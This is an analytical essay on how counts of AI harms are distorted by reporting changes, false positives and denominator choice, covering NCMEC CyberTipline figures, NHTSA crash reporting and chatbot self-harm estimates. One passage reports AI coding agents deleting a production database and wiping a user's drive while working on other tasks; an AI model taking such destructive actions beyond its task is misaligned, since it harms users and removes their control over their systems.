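On 2 February 2026, Atherton published one of the AIID's regular roundups, a blog post about the 108 incidents added over the previous three months. One heading was "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

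Abraham and colleagues, who include the AIID's executive director, cite this case as a warning. An informal blog post came to be called a "study", which they see as a sign of how much the public wants such findings and how carefully researchers need to make them. The post described what editors had added to a database, including one incident from 2020. It had no denominator or comparison group, so it couldn't show how common deepfake fraud was, though the fraud may have reached an industrial scale.

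PaymentsJournal reported that the AIID had documented "more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents" between November 2025 and January 2026, but this figure appears to be the 108 new incidents of every kind. The roundup for that period has no full breakdown by type, but the next one does. In it, Atherton put 22 of 109 new incidents under synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud. Other categories also included deepfakes, but far too few to bring the deepfake total above a hundred.

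A reader would have caught both problems by checking whether a figure counts events that happened in a period or entries added during it, and whether it covers one type of harm or all of them.

### What the databases are good for

Incident databases are useful even if their trends are unreliable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident data besides tracking trends, including finding new risks and preventing repeats of old ones. A single well-documented case can show that a harm is possible, whatever the reporting rate.

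In early 2026, Atherton noticed a cluster of seven incidents in which AI agents or similar tools had gone wrong while doing ordinary work. One coding agent reportedly deleted a company's production database while working on a different task, and another wiped a user's drive while trying to clear a cache. Seven cases can't show how often this happens, but they are enough to help a software company decide whether to let an agent delete files without asking.

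Abraham and colleagues similarly argue for reading the entries instead of just counting them. Using only the AIID, they identified Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and its exit in 2023. Two of these events matched important changes in the collision record. They already knew the history, so this isn't a fair test of what outsiders could have worked out, but a monthly count contains none of this detail.

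Richards and colleagues accept that news stories rarely have enough technical detail for engineers to learn from. They used the database to study how companies and governments respond to harm, and found that only five of 163 reports tagged as responses were official statements from a developer or deployer.

Counts can also serve as a lower bound on real harm, but only if false allegations and double counting are rare compared with the incidents the database misses. The AIID records allegations without judging whether they are true. In a case at a New Jersey high school, students and staff reported seeing AI-generated nude images of pupils, but police had not recovered any. For most harms the lower bound is still a safe assumption, because newspapers report so few of them.

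The editors acknowledge these limits. Atherton reminds readers in the roundups that many entries describe older events and that the database holds only a fraction of the incidents that occur. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the AIID series, states that the true number is probably higher and that the counts for past years keep changing.

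## When reporting changes

Some counts of harms come from companies' direct reports to an official body rather than from journalists. They depend on the law, the wording of the reporting form and how widely companies search. A change to any of these can multiply the count within months, as happened to US figures linking AI to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

### How the count reached 1.5 million

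The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs the CyberTipline. US online companies must by law report suspected child sexual abuse material to it, and the public can also submit reports. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the tipline received 4,700 AI-linked reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC added an option to flag files as AI-generated only in October 2023, so companies had that option for at most three months of the first year counted.

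In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated child sexual abuse images flooding the internet. A day later the newspaper clarified in a correction, quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, that the reports also covered attempts to create such material. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports and OpenAI 75,000.

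The number came from a box labelled "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had interviewed companies and NCMEC about AI-generated CSAM earlier that year. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies tick the box for very different reasons. A user may have generated an abusive image, typed a request for one or uploaded an existing image with a prompt. Or the company may have found photographs of real victims in the data it was collecting to train a model. Companies can explain why they ticked the box in a free-text field, but they don't have to.

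Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that, according to an Amazon spokesperson, none of the company's reports were of AI-generated material (republished in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). Almost all came from scans of training data, which compared each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with a database of known abuse images. Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, which produced many false positives. At least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 (380,000 of 485,000) therefore involved no AI-generated material.

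Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 reports that its scans produced in 2025. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) as false positives. That left 26,500 of the 1,120,171 reports it had filed across all its services that year.

Those 26,500 reports would be a 59% fall from the 64,195 that Amazon and its subsidiaries filed in 2024. Before the retraction, the same comparison showed a 17-fold rise. The fall isn't reliable either, because 30,759 of the 2024 reports came from Amazon AI Services, the unit that filed the training-data reports, and the published review covers only 2025.

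A scanner can be wrong about 99.60% of the files it flags and still be right about nearly all the files it checks. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means two billion, about one in 1,800 was a false match. The two error rates differ because the first is a share of flagged files and the second is a share of all scanned files. When real cases are very rare, even a small error rate per scanned file produces far more false matches than true ones.

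The equation of exposure, harm per use and reporting rate also leaves out false reports, which can keep increasing even after the reporting rate reaches 100%.

### What remains after the retraction

Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports from the 1.5 million total leaves about 400,000. NCMEC's *Generative AI*, a later version of its page, now gives "more than 400,000" for 2025. The growth rate depends on whether Amazon's reports are also subtracted from the 2024 figure.

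| Reports compared | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-linked reports | 67,000 | 1,500,000 | 22-fold |
| Amazon AI Services removed from 2025 only | 67,000 | 400,000 | 6-fold |
| Amazon AI Services removed from both years | 36,000 | 400,000 | 11-fold |

The third row assumes that Amazon ticked the AI box on all 30,759 of its AI unit's reports in 2024, which nobody has confirmed. If it ticked the box on none of them, the second row is right. Growth was therefore somewhere between six-fold and 11-fold. Removing a suspect reporter from only the later year can make growth look too small.

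EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (November 2026) covered an estimate from Childlight, a child-safety institute, that AI-linked reports had risen by more than 8,400% since 2023. The arithmetic is correct, since 400,000 is about 85 times the 2023 count of 4,700. The 400,000 already excludes Amazon's false positives, but the 4,700 is a weak baseline because companies were not yet used to the new option on the form. Childlight itself cautions that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

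### 7,000 or 182,000?

NCMEC has published two very different figures for what users did with AI in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) lists over 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* refers to more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it. The larger figure appears to be the sum of three categories:

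| Category | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 4% |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate it | 30,000 | 16% |
| Users putting a CSAM file into an AI tool without a text prompt | 145,000 | 80% |
| **Total** | **182,000** | **100%** |

Most of the 182,000 therefore depends on what the last category means. NCMEC describes it in one place as using AI to "alter or manipulate" CSAM files and in another as using it to "engage or alter" them. The second wording could include someone who uploaded a file without getting anything back. That person still had an abuse image, so such a report may describe a serious crime, but it doesn't show that AI created a new image.

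The figure for reports that clearly involve finished AI-generated material is 7,000. The better figure for suspected misuse of AI tools with such material is 182,000. Neither is a count of images, offenders or victims.

The full breakdown also includes 12,000 reports of CSAM that other companies found in training data, 3,000 about other uses such as chat-based exploitation, and 133,000 that were too vague to classify. With the 182,000, these total 330,000, which is 70,000 short of the 400,000, perhaps because NCMEC has since enlarged the vague category. EconoTimes puts that category at more than 200,000, which would bring the total to about 397,000 if the others stayed the same. So NCMEC can't tell what AI had to do with roughly half of the remaining reports.

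### Did the harm rise anyway?

The retraction removed false reports from the count, but it doesn't show that the underlying harm stayed the same. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. The head of the tipline had just told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports had arrived in "really, really small volumes".

That description doesn't fit the numbers. OpenAI filed 75,000 reports in six months, more than the 67,000 that all companies and the public filed in 2024. Even if all 67,000 had concerned users misusing AI tools, the 182,000 such reports in 2025 would be a 2.7-fold increase. Pfefferkorn may still be right about finished AI-generated images, since only 7,000 reports clearly involve them, but NCMEC has given no comparable figure for 2024.

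Companies also failed to use the checkbox for most of the AI-generated content they sent. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in tipline reports. Companies had marked just over 11,000 as AI-generated, about 7% of the staff's number. Over a million "Generative AI" reports filed on the same form contained no AI-generated content.

Other evidence points to a real problem that may be growing. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, and the IWF's separate count of AI images rose sharply in the first half of 2026 (IWF, 2026). I think reports of users misusing AI tools almost certainly rose in 2025. It is impossible to tell from the tipline's figures how much of that rise came from more misuse and how much from better detection by AI companies.

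The number of reports may fall next, because Amazon says it improved its scanner in 2026 and substantially cut false positives. If it filed only as many reports as it confirmed for 2025 and nothing else changed, the annual total would drop from 1.5 million to about 404,000, or by 73%. A headline about that drop in AI child abuse reports would mislead in the same way as headlines about the earlier rise. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting system to allow clearer and more detailed categories. That should improve the data but will probably create another break in the series.

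### When a law makes reporting compulsory

Two other categories of tipline report rose sharply in 2025. Reports of online enticement, in which someone contacts a child online to commit a sexual offence or abduction, rose 158% to 1.4 million. Reports of child sex trafficking rose 323%. Both figures include cases that don't involve AI. NCMEC says the REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, affected both categories. The law requires online companies to report enticement and trafficking in the same way as CSAM.

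The law came into force partway through the starting year, so the 323% compares a full year of compulsory reporting with a year when reporting was partly voluntary. The last full year before the law, 2023, is a better starting point. Online platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports that year and 105,877 in 2025, a 12.5-fold increase.

Better reporting alone could explain a 12.5-fold rise only if the earlier reporting rate was very low. If trafficking didn't change and every report was genuine, platforms reported at most 8% of cases in 2023 (1 ÷ 12.5), because they can't have reported more than 100% in 2025. A rate below 8% is quite plausible for a crime that platforms had no duty to report.

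The same calculation can rule out better reporting as the main cause of an increase. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that US aviation systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. More complete reporting could therefore raise the count by only about 10% (1 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.10). If reported collisions doubled, most of the increase would have to be real, unless false or duplicate reports had also multiplied.

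The REPORT Act probably made the count more accurate but the trend less accurate. NCMEC describes the new trafficking figures as "a more realistic reflection" of the problem. That is a good reason to welcome the law, but it doesn't justify quoting the 323% increase as growth in trafficking.

Financial sextortion gives a hint about the underlying trend in enticement. In these cases an offender obtains a sexual image, often from a teenage boy, and demands money. NCMEC counts them as online enticement, but they rose only 37%, from about 100 a day to 137, while the whole category rose 158%, possibly because victims and families were already reporting many sextortion cases before the law. If so, the 37% figure is less distorted than the 158%, though it covers only one crime and can't represent all enticement.

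Reports directly from victims more than doubled, to over 5,700. The REPORT Act places no duty on victims, so it can't directly explain that increase. More victims may have come forward because they had heard of the tipline, but the increase is some evidence that the law doesn't account for the whole rise in reports.

### A rule change that lowers the count

Since 2021, an order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required the companies it names to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays attentive. A crash can count if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

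NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the crash-reporting rules from 16 June 2025. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they report a crash only if theirs was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object.

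Under the amendment, companies no longer have to report a minor bump in which another driver runs into a self-driving car. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) confirms that the agency wanted to filter out many crashes in which a stationary car was hit. The amendment also ended most duplicate reporting, in which a car's manufacturer and operator each reported the same crash.

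Imagine a fleet that has 100 crashes a month, 25 of them minor bumps caused by other drivers. Under the old rules, every crash is reported, and 20 are reported by two companies, which makes 120 reports. The new rules exclude the minor bumps and the duplicates, which leaves 75 reports. Reports have fallen by 37.5%, although the fleet still has 100 crashes a month. Counting each reported crash once would still show a fall of 25%.

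NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* publishes the data before and after 16 June 2025 in separate files, which makes the break easy to find. A trend that spans both files should include only crashes that both versions of the rules cover, such as self-driving car crashes in which an airbag went off. NHTSA also used to select crashes for its charts by whether the vehicle was equipped with an automated driving system, and now selects them by which system was on.

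Even an unbroken series wouldn't give a fair comparison between manufacturers. Companies with connected cars may learn of a crash almost immediately, while others may depend on a customer to tell them. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports criticised the new order for not meaningfully addressing under-reporting. NHTSA collects no mileage under the order and describes it as an early-warning system that isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

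In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form. It said it left the 30-second window unchanged partly because a significant change could make trends harder to compare. The reporting duty runs for three years from 24 April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so another break in the data is possible by 2028.

### The new AI incident laws

AI incident counts will soon have similar breaks because the EU AI Act creates two duties to report "serious incidents". Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". This duty began in August 2025, and reports go to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, and reports go to national authorities. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU institutions have since moved to delay it, so an analyst needs to check the date for the type of system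 in question.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in 2027. Both apply to only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the two laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Most of the scams and deepfakes in the AI Incident Database would fall far below that threshold.

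These laws may not produce a usable public trend for some time. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. They also note that the two state laws don't require public disclosure. The laws could still affect news-based databases. A company that sets up monitoring to comply will find more incidents, and if a filing leaks or leads to an investigation, journalists may cover an event that would otherwise have stayed private.

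A new register's first growth rate compares its second year with its first, when companies are still working out what to report. With thresholds this high, the counts may also be too small for a percentage change to mean much.

Compulsory reporting can reduce the information available. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns that the prospect of fines can deter people from reporting voluntarily. A company that used to describe its near misses openly might begin to report only what the law requires. A public count of incidents could then fall even though regulators had started to learn more.

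Analysts also disagree about which laws count as AI incident reporting mandates. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting mandate outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also includes China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. A worldwide total of "reported AI incidents" would depend heavily on whether it included those reports.

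### How to spot a break

The first thing to check when reports increase is who filed the additional ones. If Amazon AI Services ticked the AI box on all its reports in 2024, it accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in AI-linked reports the following year. A company's share of the increase is more informative than its share of the total, because reporting is often concentrated even in normal years. Five companies filed more than 75% of all tipline reports in 2025. If one company dominates the increase, recalculating without it in both years shows how much reporting by the other companies changed.

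The next thing to check is the timing, using monthly figures if they exist. If a jump begins when a law, form or scanner comes into use, that change probably contributed to it. Laws and forms have public start dates, but a company's internal changes usually don't. Amazon AI Services went from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in early 2025 without any new law on CSAM, and only Amazon could have explained the jump at the time.

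Comparing severe cases with minor ones is another useful check. Deaths, hospital admissions and airbag deployments are harder to overlook than minor damage, so their reporting rate should change less. If minor cases triple while severe ones stay level, better reporting or a wider definition is the more likely explanation. A similar check for the tipline is to count only the reports police could use. According to The Washington Times (2026), NCMEC told a US senator that none of Amazon AI Services' reports in 2025 were actionable, so this count would have excluded the entire spike.

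The severity check is less reliable when severe cases rise, because better reporting can increase their number even if the harm itself hasn't grown. Reports of "sadistic online exploitation", in which groups or individuals push children to harm themselves or others, rose by more than 125% in 2025. These are among the most severe cases the tipline receives, but NCMEC attributes the increase largely to better reporting by companies.

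A source that the reporting change didn't affect, such as victims' own reports after the REPORT Act, can help to show whether the trend is real. If no such source exists, it is safest to give separate trends for the periods before and after the change. Statistical methods can sometimes join the two, but they require an estimate of how much the reporting rate changed.

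## Choosing the denominator

Even when reporting is steady, whether an incident rate rises or falls can depend on how analysts measure exposure, and they can usually choose from several measures.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems in use, treats exposure as part of the question rather than as a correction to make afterwards. "How often does a conversation with this chatbot go wrong?" and "How likely is a user to come to harm this year?" are both reasonable questions but need different denominators.

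### What to count

A denominator should count real opportunities for the harm in question. One test is whether the harm could have happened in a unit picked at random. If a bank divides complaints about its chatbot by all visits to its website, most of those visits fail this test because the visitor never opened the chatbot. A second test is whether each event in the numerator happened in one of the units counted. If some of the complaints came from the bank's phone app but the denominator covers only website conversations, the rate will be too high.

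| Denominator | A harm it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Crashes of self-driving cars | The fleet moves to easier or harder roads |
| Conversations | Harmful chatbot replies | Most conversations have nothing to do with the harm |
| Users | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Each user starts to use it more |
| Decisions | Unfair rejections by hiring software | Nobody records which decisions the software influenced |
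| Deployed systems | Security flaws in installed software | One system serves ten people and another serves ten million |
| People at risk | Losses to deepfake scams | The rate rises with the number of scams, even if fewer of them succeed |

Users are easy to count, but how much each person uses a system varies. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it. If each user has twice as many conversations, harm per user can double even though each conversation is as safe as before.

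Counting deployed systems can hide even more of the growth in their use. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the share of US police jurisdictions using facial recognition rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024. Over the same period, police searches on one commercial system doubled. A wrongful arrest based on facial recognition starts with a search, so the number of jurisdictions could badly understate the growth in people's exposure to this risk.

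The denominator also has to be large enough. Severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in safety, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*.

### One hospital, three rates

Santoro uses healthcare to show how much the choice of denominator matters. The smallest unit he considers is a model output, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds. A larger unit is an AI-assisted decision, in which the software makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The largest is a patient encounter in which any AI system is active, even in a trivial role.

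Here is how the three could work out in an imaginary hospital:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 12 | 15 | +25% |
| Model outputs | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | +100% |
| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 25,000 | +25% |
| Patient encounters with AI | 5,000 | 5,000 | none |
| **Harms per million outputs** | 12 | 7.5 | −37.5% |
| **Harms per 1,000 decisions** | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |
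| **Harms per 1,000 encounters** | 2.4 | 3.0 | +25% |

Depending on the denominator, the rate for the same 15 harms fell by more than a third, stayed level or rose by a quarter. The fall in harms per output is the least convincing of these results, because the hospital could have doubled its outputs just by setting the software to recalculate every patient's risk score twice as often.

If the worry is that clinicians follow bad advice, decisions are the best denominator, because that is where the software affects care. Most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI, but Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. Encounters are a better denominator when the software fails to give a warning it should have given, because without a recommendation there is no AI-assisted decision to count.

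Santoro points out that each denominator also implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output directs attention to the model and its developer, while a rate per decision also depends on how well clinicians judge the model's advice.

None of these rates can show that AI caused the harm. That would take a comparison with similar patients treated without it. An average can also hide large differences between groups, so Santoro wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Suppose that uninsured patients accounted for a fifth of the imaginary hospital's encounters in year 2 and ten of the 15 harms. Their rate would be 10 per 1,000 encounters, eight times the rate for insured patients.

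### Writing the question first

Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing the denominator by writing a full question before looking for data. Their template, SORT, has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject and opportunity define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator.

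For the imaginary hospital, one SORT question would be "Among patients whose clinicians received an AI recommendation, how many came to harm each calendar year after the clinician followed it?" Writing out the question shows what the phrase "AI harms in healthcare" leaves undecided, such as whether to include patients whose clinicians ignored good advice.

A question can also be too narrow. An incident database may contain very few full matches for a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, but many partial matches, such as cases where the person was an adult or survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may need broadening.

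The next step is to estimate the numerator and denominator for both periods. A direct measurement from an authoritative source is best, then an estimate from several partial sources, then a range from experts. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the method is to give no answer.

### How the self-harm estimate works

The earlier estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm is an answer to a SORT question about US users. "Harmful" still covers both encouraging suicidal thoughts and failing to discourage them.

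News reports provided few usable cases. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case from 2024 and three from 2025 remained after duplicates and articles about general patterns were removed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore based their estimate on figures for chatbot use. The table shows how the estimate was calculated for the first and last months, with weekly numbers calculated from their inputs.

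| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Share of them in the US | 18% | 18% |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic | about 75% | about 60% |
| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Share with a relevant conversation in a week | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Relevant conversations per week | 51,000 | 365,000 |
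| Share that were harmful | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations per week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

The traffic shares are rounded, so the December column doesn't multiply out exactly. The monthly figures add up to the annual totals given earlier. Relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million and harmful ones from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%.

The last row of the table shows that the estimated number of harmful conversations was slightly lower at the end of the two years than at the beginning, which the annual figures don't show. If the number of users grew steadily during 2025, harmful conversations peaked at roughly 150,000 a week in July and then fell by about 80%, because the assumed harmful share dropped when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Almost four-fifths of the year's total came from the first seven months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge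 that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This measure is narrower than the SORT question, which also covers people who want support but have no plan. The figure is also a single estimate from October 2025, applied to two full years and to every company's chatbots. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot.

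Errors in the number of conversations have little effect on the rate, but they change the totals. For example, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's user base has become more global, while the estimate uses a US share of 18% throughout. If the true US share fell by a quarter between the two years, relevant conversations would have grown 2.25-fold instead of threefold, and harmful ones by 25% instead of 67%, but the harmful share would still have fallen from 60% to 33%.

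### The weakest assumption

The estimate's weakest assumption is that real conversations go wrong as often as OpenAI's test conversations. OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad replies, and says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high.

If the tests exaggerated the harmful share by the same factor in both years, the relative change in the rate would be the same. For example, if real conversations went wrong only a tenth as often as in the tests, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the rate would have fallen from 6% to 3.3%.

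But the tests may exaggerate the improvement too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built these kinds of tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model would probably score better on those cases even if it were no better overall, because the tests leave out cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

OpenAI's other measurements show how uncertain the improvement is. Harmful replies fell by 87% between GPT-4o, the older model, and the October 2025 version of GPT-5, based on the shares that Mengesha and colleagues used. OpenAI reports that clinicians who compared answers from the same two models found only 52% fewer undesired answers. Applying the 52% reduction from August onwards gives about 5.2 million harmful conversations in 2025. The rate would still fall, from 60% to about 43%, but the total would more than double.

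The evidence is better for the last step, from the August version of GPT-5 to the October one. The estimated harmful share fell from 20% to 8%, a 60% reduction. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in inadequate replies in real use. Two other self-harm tests in the addendum show smaller reductions, of 47% and 44%. All of these figures come from the company that makes the model, but they all show a reduction.

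### Four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues turn the two trends into one of four labels:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue as before |

The self-harm case is classified as "mitigating". To allow for uncertainty, the analysis assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and classified each set. The results were 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating, which are the unrounded versions of the weights given earlier.

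The formula moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the simulations differ on the direction of a trend, so the 58.6% figure is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. Without that adjustment, the same inputs put about 82% of the simulations in mitigating, 14% in escalating and 4% in unclassifiable.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed ranges, which are rough guesses. If the harm estimates could be off by a factor of three, the adjusted weights would be about 39% mitigating, 49% unclassifiable and 12% escalating. The model draws errors in harm and exposure independently, although both estimates use the same numbers of users. This makes the trend look less certain than it is. On the other hand, the model does not account for tests that favor newer AI models. The percentages suggest that "mitigating" is the most likely label, but they should not be treated as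 precise odds.

### Incidents and use across the industry

In an appendix to their insurance report, Trout and colleagues tried to create an equivalent of road deaths per mile for all of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. No single source covers all of these systems, so they combined several into an incident index and a usage index, both starting at 1 in 2023.

| Incident index | Usage index |
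|---|---|
| AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's content moderation and child-safety reports | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's banned accounts and child-safety reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI | Tokens (pieces of text or other data) that models process |
| | Business spending on access to models, counted twice |

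They divided each series by its own 2023 value where one existed and averaged the results. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage was therefore 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen by about 80%.

To check whether one source was responsible for the fall, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, then without every possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception excluded both the AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, which have hardly any data for 2023.

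When one series was removed, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11.2% to 30.9% of its 2023 level, depending on the series. The lower figure looks like a mistake because it requires the usage index to jump from 19.26 to 33.58 when ChatGPT's weekly users are left out, and removing one series from an average weighted this way could raise it to only about 24. The lowest possible ratio would then be about 16% of its 2023 level, but the trend is downward either way.

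The ratio depends much more on which incidents are compared with which kind of use. AIID incidents roughly doubled in two years while business spending grew 25-fold, so that ratio fell to 8.7% of its starting value, or by about 70% a year. Only one comparison takes both figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5%.

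Business spending fails the basic test for a denominator, because most of the incidents involve consumers. Trout and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, and count business spending twice because their report is mainly about companies. The numerator and denominator match better in the OpenAI comparison, but the numerator measures enforcement. A company that invests in finding violations will take more action even if its users behave no worse, so the true fall in harm per message could be larger than 12.5%.

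Trout and colleagues list many other biases. They suspect that boredom with routine failures lowers AIID counts much more than press attention raises them. If so, the ratio exaggerates the improvement. Company disclosures include prevented harms, and notices to OpenAI under EU law may include duplicates. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers' interest as well as on harm. Anthropic's series has no meaningful starting value, since the company had no data on bans for 2023 and made no child-safety reports that year.

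Removing series one or two at a time can't reveal a bias that most of them share. The three annual data points are also too few to test the trend statistically. Trout and colleagues conclude that use is growing substantially faster than incidents, and their data support this. They don't make the much stronger claim that each use became 80% safer.

### When the rate falls and harm grows

Critics can object that dividing by fast-growing use makes mounting harm look like progress. In the insurance report, the incident index nearly quadrupled while incidents per use fell by 80%. Use grew 19-fold, so that ratio would have had to fall by 95% to keep the number of incidents level. In the self-harm case, conversations tripled, so the harmful share would have had to fall from 60% to 20%.

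The usual reply is that rates and totals serve different purposes, since a passenger in a self-driving car needs to know the risk per trip, while a hospital needs to know how many injured people to expect. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a "mitigating" label can apply even when harm is large and growing, and advise reading the label together with the underlying estimates.

This reply is correct, but a rate can also use population as its denominator. The US has about 340 million residents, so the estimated harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, from about seven per 1,000 residents in 2024 to about 12 in 2025. When the population barely grows, this rate follows the total. Public-health officials often use such rates to show the burden on society.

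A distinction from law and economics, included in Trout and colleagues' glossary, helps explain the disagreement. People can reduce the harm they cause by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity. A rate per use measures only care. If a company cuts the harm per conversation by 44% but triples the number of conversations, total harm still rises. A report that gives only the rate per use shows the benefit of the company's added care but not the effect of its growth.

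Neither number accounts for harm the technology prevented, such as when a chatbot persuaded someone to call a helpline. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract that prevented harm. Rates per use also treat all incidents alike. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. The rate per use could fall even if they are right.

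### Use that carries no risk

In most uses of a general-purpose chatbot, a given harm could not arise. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If people sent twice as many messages about everything else, such as recipes and spreadsheets, that share would fall to about 0.025%, even though the same number of people would be in distress.

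A change in what people use a chatbot for can have a similar effect. Writing tasks fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21% in 2026, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). Suppose a failure, such as an invented quotation, happens only in writing tasks and stays as common in them as before. Its rate across all requests would still fall by 38% (1 − 21/34 ≈ 0.38).

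Token counts are even easier to inflate. Trout and colleagues note that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can use many times more tokens for a slightly better answer. Google also runs AI on ordinary search queries, which adds tokens without adding the kind of use that most recorded incidents involve.

The solution is to count only relevant use. The self-harm estimate is an attempt at this, since it starts from the 0.15% of users. But this requires a way to identify relevant conversations, and OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to catch enough real cases. If a new version flags more harmless conversations, the denominator grows and the harmful share falls. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

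A tiny share can still represent many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the 0.15% figure, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so that share is at least 1.2 million people a week.

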